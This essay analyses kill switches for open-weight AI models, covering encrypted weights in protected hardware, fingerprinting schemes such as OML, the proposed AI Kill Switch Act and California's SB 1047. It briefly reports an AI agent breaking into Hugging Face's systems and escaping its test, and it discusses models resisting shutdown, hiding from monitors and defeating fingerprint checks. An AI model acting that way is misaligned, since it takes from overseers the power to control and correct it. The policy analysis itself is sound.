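A developer can withhold part of a model under existing law and with existing chips. One option is to publish the weights encrypted and release the key only to protected hardware. Many recent processors, including Nvidia's data-centre chips, can set aside an area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware sends the developer a signed statement of which software is running there. If the developer approves, it sends the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The approved software deletes each key after, say, a day, so the developer can shut the model down by no longer sending keys.

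Unlike a licence on the chip itself, this switch applies to one particular model. But it has to work every time, because an owner who extracts the decrypted weights once can post them online for anyone to use without the key. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between a computer's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker can use those keys to forge the signed statement. The attack requires physical access to the machine. A cloud company can reasonably defend against it by restricting that access, but the machine's owner already has it.

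Another option is to publish most of the model and keep a few layers on the developer's server. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which passes 16,384 numbers to the next for every token. If Meta had kept six layers in the middle, each user's computer would have to send those numbers to Meta and wait for the result:

16,384 numbers × 2 bytes = about 33 kilobytes for each token.

That isn't much data, but the model has to finish one token before it starts the next, so a 50-millisecond delay per token would add 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. The model would stop for everyone when Meta turned off its server, and it would not work offline.

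Users could also try to rebuild the missing part. They would have a record of what they sent to the server and what it returned, which is the kind of data they need to train six replacement layers, and this should cost far less than training all 126. The developer could withhold more layers, but it would then run more of the model itself, and at some point it might as well host the whole thing.

### OML, a proposal for owner-controlled models

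*OML* (short for "open, monetizable and loyal"), a 2024 paper by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, is the most explicit attempt to combine local use with control by the owner. In the ideal version, anyone could download the model, but each question would need the owner's permission. The user's software would send the owner only a hash of the question, so the owner would never see what people were asking. The owner would sign the hash, perhaps for a fee. The model would answer properly if it received both the question and a valid signature, and produce rubbish otherwise. The owner could therefore shut the model down by refusing to sign.

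The hard part is stopping users from removing the signature check, and the paper considers three ways to do it. Obfuscation scrambles the program to make the check hard to find, but this may only delay a skilled programmer. Protected hardware has the weakness that TEE.fail exposed. Computing directly on encrypted numbers offers much stronger protection but is far too slow for a large language model.

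The version the researchers built, OML 1.0, is designed to detect misuse afterwards rather than prevent it. Before releasing a model, the owner trains it to give particular, unlikely answers to thousands of secret questions, called fingerprints. Companies that want to offer the model publicly agree to report their use and put down a deposit. Checkers pose as ordinary customers and ask some of the secret questions. If a company's service gives the secret answers and the company hasn't reported those queries, it loses its deposit.

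This assumes that the company can't tell a secret question from a normal one, that the checkers aren't working with the company, and that the company has something to lose. The service also has to be public, because the checkers can't send questions to a model on a private computer.

The fingerprints themselves did well in early tests. In 2025 Nasery and colleagues, some of whom had worked on OML, put 24,576 of them into Llama-3.1-8B without noticeably harming the model, and many survived ordinary fine-tuning. Having so many helps because a company sees each question the checker asks and could block it afterwards. Even if each fingerprint works only once, 24,576 are enough for about 67 checks a day for a year. Later in 2025, though, Nasery and another group of colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting methods and completely evaded many of them while keeping the model useful.

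A perfect fingerprint could help an owner prove in court that a company was using a withdrawn model. It still wouldn't be a kill switch, because the model would keep running in the meantime.

### Are these models still open-weight?

OML 1.0 can't stop anyone from running a model released under it, because the model is still open-weight. If the weights are encrypted, people can download the file but can run it only while the developer allows, so the model is not open-weight. They also can't freely inspect the weights, fine-tune them or make a smaller version for cheaper hardware, which are some of the main reasons to want an open model. A model with missing layers is partly open, but the published part is of little use alone.

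Such a release still has advantages over a hosted model. With OML's ideal design or protected hardware, a hospital could keep patients' records on its own computers. But the hospital would depend on the developer as Signal's users depend on Signal's servers, and would lose the model if the developer went bankrupt.

That dependence made switches last in other open-source software, so in principle both methods could work. The dependence is stronger with chips, because a new company would need years and billions of dollars to make a competitive AI chip, whereas a programmer can fork a messaging app in an afternoon. Still, China already makes its own AI chips, and a US off switch would give other countries a reason to buy them. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections to the American bills in July, before any had become law.

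Withheld components create a weaker dependence, because people can choose a different model. A developer that published only an encrypted model in December 2026 would be competing with GLM-5.2, which has no lock and is already on many computers. Businesses might accept the lock if the encrypted model were clearly better, but someone who expected the developer to cut them off would have good reason to download GLM-5.2 instead.

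## Should the law require kill switches for open-weight models?

The main kill-switch bill in the US Congress would require large AI companies to be able to turn off the models they run, but it would not affect most open-weight models. If lawmakers wrote a stricter version that covered open-weight models, developers could comply only by keeping their weights private, because nobody has shown how to build a lasting switch into public weights. In practice, lawmakers have to decide whether developers may publish certain models.

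### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for the companies it calls "covered entities". Each would have to keep the technical ability to:

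- stop inference of its model;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the model down.

A company would also have 15 days to report any "covered incident" it learned about. The term includes cases where a model interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides what it is doing from a monitoring system, or escapes its operators' control. It also includes unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.

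After such an incident, the Secretary could order the company to take any of the four steps above, in proportion to the danger. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and the government would verify this.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

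A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face breach and to the June order that took Anthropic's models offline. The bill's emergency power doesn't fit either case well. It applies only after an incident has occurred, but the known reason for the June order was a jailbreak that researchers had found, and no deaths or damage were reported. The Hugging Face breach, as Broadband Breakfast points out, began during an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes structured testing. A lawyer could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agent had escaped, but the bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others.

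### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. A company is a covered entity if it operates such a system, offers it to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

Anthropic, for example, only hosts its models. It operates them, sells access to them and has shown that it can turn them off within hours. The revenue test may still leave a gap for such a company. If the $500 million has to come from a single model, a model launched in June 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, and its developer would escape the rules until 2028. By then the model might be out of date. The Secretary could close this gap by counting revenue from a company's whole family of models.

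Meta may soon both host a model and publish its weights. It offers access to a closed model called Muse Spark 1.1 and plans to release the weights of version 1.2, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Suppose Meta also hosted version 1.2 and earned $500 million a year from it. Meta would then be a covered entity, and it could easily shut down its own service. But the bill would require it to be able to "shut down such technology", with no words limiting this to copies that Meta controls. On a literal reading, Meta would break the rules every day after the release, at a cost of up to

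$2 million × 365 = $730 million a year.

The sponsors of the "AI Kill Switch" bill don't seem to want it to cover open-weight models. In a CNBC interview that his office reposted as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect them. He called them "a difficult problem", because people can change whatever they want once they have the files. A court would probably give the bill's text more weight than an interview, so the sponsors would be wise to state in the bill that it excludes open-weight models.

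A company that only publishes weights would almost certainly fall outside the bill. Free downloads bring in no revenue, so the company would fail the $500 million test even if a download page counted as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service. The bill also exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A developer could therefore publish a very dangerous model for free and have no duties under the Act.

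The bill could still apply to some copies of open-weight models, because a covered entity doesn't have to be the model's developer. A cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting GLM-5.2 would count, and the Secretary could order it to stop. Few hosts are likely to earn that much from one cheap model. At an average price of 20 cents per million tokens, a host would have to serve 2,500 trillion tokens a year from that model, about half of what Together AI serves across all its models.

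### The clause about weights

The Secretary would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days and then every year. The Secretary would have to consider, among other things, "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available".

A Secretary could read the clause either way, exempting open-weight developers because they have no way to comply or including them because nobody can recall their models. A future Secretary might therefore be able to extend the Act to open-weight models without another vote in Congress. Lieu also left this possibility open, telling CNBC that such models might later "be part of the alert system".

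Extending the reporting duty would be fairly harmless, since a developer can report an incident it hears about. But extending the shutdown duty would put a developer in breach as soon as it published a model's weights. Developers would probably sue, arguing that Congress would not have banned open-weight releases through one line in a list of factors.

### How California limited its shutdown rule

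California's legislature dealt with the same drafting problem in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Open-source developers feared that early drafts made them responsible for shutting down copies on other people's computers. Nobody could do that after publishing the weights, so these developers thought the bill would end open releases of large models.

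Wiener amended the bill to answer them. In the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and any copies or modified versions the developer controlled. A developer of open weights could have complied by turning off its own machines.

SB 1047 dealt with the other copies by restricting release. It would have barred developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or certain modified versions of it, would cause or help cause mass casualties or similar harm. Many open-source developers disliked this rule too, because it would have made them responsible for other people's changes. But developers could at least have tried to follow it by testing a model before publishing it.

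Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, so the veto is little evidence of what he thought of the shutdown clause. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require a shutdown capability. The AI Kill Switch Act has no rule about releasing models and, unlike SB 1047, isn't limited to copies that the developer controls.

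### The bill's prospects

In late November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse and must be reintroduced. He will be in a better position in the new Congress, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. Democrats will also control both chambers (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). But President Trump said before the election that he would veto Democratic bills, so Lieu may need Republican partners like Moran even more.

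A similar bill has already failed once in the Senate. In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul suggested a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because he thought it would cause delay. Kennedy told Fox News, in *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026), that Senate Republicans had "no appetite" to act.

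Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports. It has become part of an argument over whether federal rules should override state ones, and that argument may make it harder to pass any AI bill in the few weeks left.

### Who should hold the switch?

Lieu mainly argues that the government already shuts down models and does it badly. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026), he writes that Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" in June, with no thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Rozenshtein similarly complained that there is no coherent standard for using this power, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

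That is a good argument for writing the rules down in advance. But the bill would leave the export-control power in place, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could keep using that power instead.

Lieu also compares the bill to product recalls and to erasing a stolen iPhone. The iPhone comparison favours his opponents, because the phone's owner decides when to erase it. Recalls are closer to what he proposes, but nobody can collect every copy of a model's open weights the way a food company can collect its unsold stock from the shops.

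Critics worry about who would decide to use a kill switch. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, write that it is "dangerously unclear" who would use such switches, what they would turn off and when this would be justified.

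The bill's wording partly supports them. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case, outside testing, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. AI agents do this in small ways all the time, so an administration that wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident. The order would have to be proportionate and the company could go to court, but a week without its main product might do serious damage before the court ruled.

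Kennedy's bill would avoid this danger by leaving the decision with the companies. But a company may be slow to turn off a product that earns it millions of dollars a day. It may also keep an off switch without a law requiring one. Bill Gates told NBC that models can't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring, Giella reports. His view is reasonable for hosted models, since the June order worked without any special equipment.

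Other critics, as in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), fear that the switch itself would cause a disaster. If airports and power companies relied on one model, a false alarm or a hacker could stop them all. For a hosted model, the bill adds little to this danger. It doesn't give the government a direct line into a company's computers, and a hacker who got in could already turn off the servers. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and could have operations moved to a backup system. The fear is more reasonable for a switch inside every downloaded copy, because anyone who stole the signing key might be able to stop every copy.

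Stopping one model may also achieve little when others can do the same things. Krikorian cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten tries and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. If the government stopped one of these models to prevent criminal use, criminals could switch to the other. The existence of substitutes matters much less if a particular model is out of control, because the order then stops the system causing the trouble.

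### The case for having no switch

On 24 July 2026, the day after Lieu introduced his bill, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter asking policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Meta and Palantir signed at once. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend but Anthropic did not. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

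The letter was probably aimed more at other restrictions than at Lieu's bill. Willison thought it was meant to stop the government from limiting open-weight models on safety grounds, as it had just done with Fable. MacCarthy connects the wider industry campaign to officials who wanted to restrict Chinese models because their developers had allegedly trained them on American models' outputs. MacCarthy is probably at least partly right, since the letter discusses that practice and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with it.

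Its argument still applies to kill switches. The version hosted by Microsoft (2026) says that open-weight models give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". A business that had built its product on Fable lost access in June without doing anything wrong. A business running GLM-5.2 on its own computers did not face that risk, but it would if the law required a switch in every model.

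Both sides have commercial interests, which don't show who is right. The signatories have reason to favor open weights, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computers. Anthropic sells only closed models, which gives it a reason not to join them.

But the same independence also protects criminal groups. According to the letter, closed models are "not inherently safe" either, because people can breach and misuse them. That is true, but the host of a closed model can cut off a user it catches, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

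### Testing before release

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the letter that a general ban on open-weight models would be "a terrible idea". But he wants the government to test them before release, as it tests closed ones, and to ban any that fail. In August 2026 the government's voluntary review of new models apparently excluded open-weight ones. MacCarthy finds this absurd in Meta's case. Muse Spark 1.1 had got into another company's systems during a test, and he sees no reason to test version 1.2 less because Meta plans to publish its weights.

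One objection is that people can strip out a model's safeguards after it passes the test. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them through the developer's service. This understates the difference, because the developer can monitor that service and close it. A better answer would be to have the testers remove the safeguards themselves, fine-tune the model as an attacker would, and judge what it can then do.

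A test like this would still miss some dangers. Attackers may find better methods a year later, and a model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools. Testers would also need to decide what to compare the model with. If GLM-5.2 can already do something harmful, banning a new model with the same ability would achieve little.

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because mistakes last longer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model will enable attacks costing $10 million a day. If the model is hosted and the developer stops it after two days, the expected harm is

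0.05 × 2 × $10 million = $1 million.

If the weights are public and the attacks continue for 500 days, until people have fixed the weaknesses that the model exploits, it is

0.05 × 500 × $10 million = $250 million.

To bring that back down to $1 million, the developer would need to be sure that the chance of such attacks was no more than 1 in 5,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer that can't withdraw a model needs much stronger evidence before releasing it. A fair comparison also has to count the benefits of a public model, which last longer too and survive if a government or company wrongly tries to withdraw it.

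### Tiered release

A developer can also restrict access to a model without withholding it entirely. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which access depends on how dangerous a model appears to be. Most models would stay open to everyone. For a model above a set danger threshold, the developer could let only approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank limits access to its medical data. The developer could also let people experiment with the model in a closed environment without giving them the weights.

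A developer can host a model for six months, watch how people misuse it and then publish the weights, but it can't publish the weights first and later restrict the model to its own servers. The drawback of waiting is that newer models may have overtaken this one by the time the developer publishes it.

Giving the weights to approved researchers is also risky, because one careless or dishonest researcher can make them public. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, and someone posted the files publicly within about a week. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers avoids this risk and gives the developer a working kill switch.

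Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without direct access to them. They and the letter's signatories disagree most on this point, because whoever decides which models are too dangerous would have a great deal of power over everyone else.

A US law that made developers get approval before publishing weights would probably end up in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal risks, concludes that approval rules may raise questions of procedural due process, a company's right to a fair procedure. Developers might also argue that publishing weights is speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but nobody can read a table of billions of weights the way programmers read source code.

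### Foreign developers

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so an American release rule would miss many of the models it targets. Lieu's bill would let the Secretary investigate abroad where the law allows, and its definitions are not limited to American companies. But a US agency can't easily collect a fine from a Beijing company with no American assets.

The $100 million threshold may exclude some foreign models anyway. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The bill might also count the computing used in earlier experiments, but that computing would have to cost about 17 times as much as the final run for V3 to reach the threshold.

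MacCarthy would enforce a ban through American companies instead. He argues that people who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service like Amazon's, and US law can reach both. But determined users could download the model from a Chinese site and run it on their own machines. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights "are shared globally in minutes".

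MacCarthy replies that a ban would still drive the model underground, where ordinary companies would not want to use it. LimeWire's history suggests he is right about ordinary users, but a government trying to prevent a biological attack cares mostly about the few people who would keep looking for the model.

A ban would also give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to cooperate. MacCarthy suggests making safety testing a condition of entry to the US market for every model, open or closed. This would put some pressure on a company like Z.ai, which sells hosted access as well as giving away weights, but less on a developer that earns nothing in America.

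MacCarthy therefore thinks the US needs China's help, and he pointed to AI safety talks that the two governments planned to begin in September 2026. China may have its own reasons to limit what its companies publish. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that people were already asking whether Beijing would restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests. The Chinese government could stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, whereas the US could act only after the files were online.
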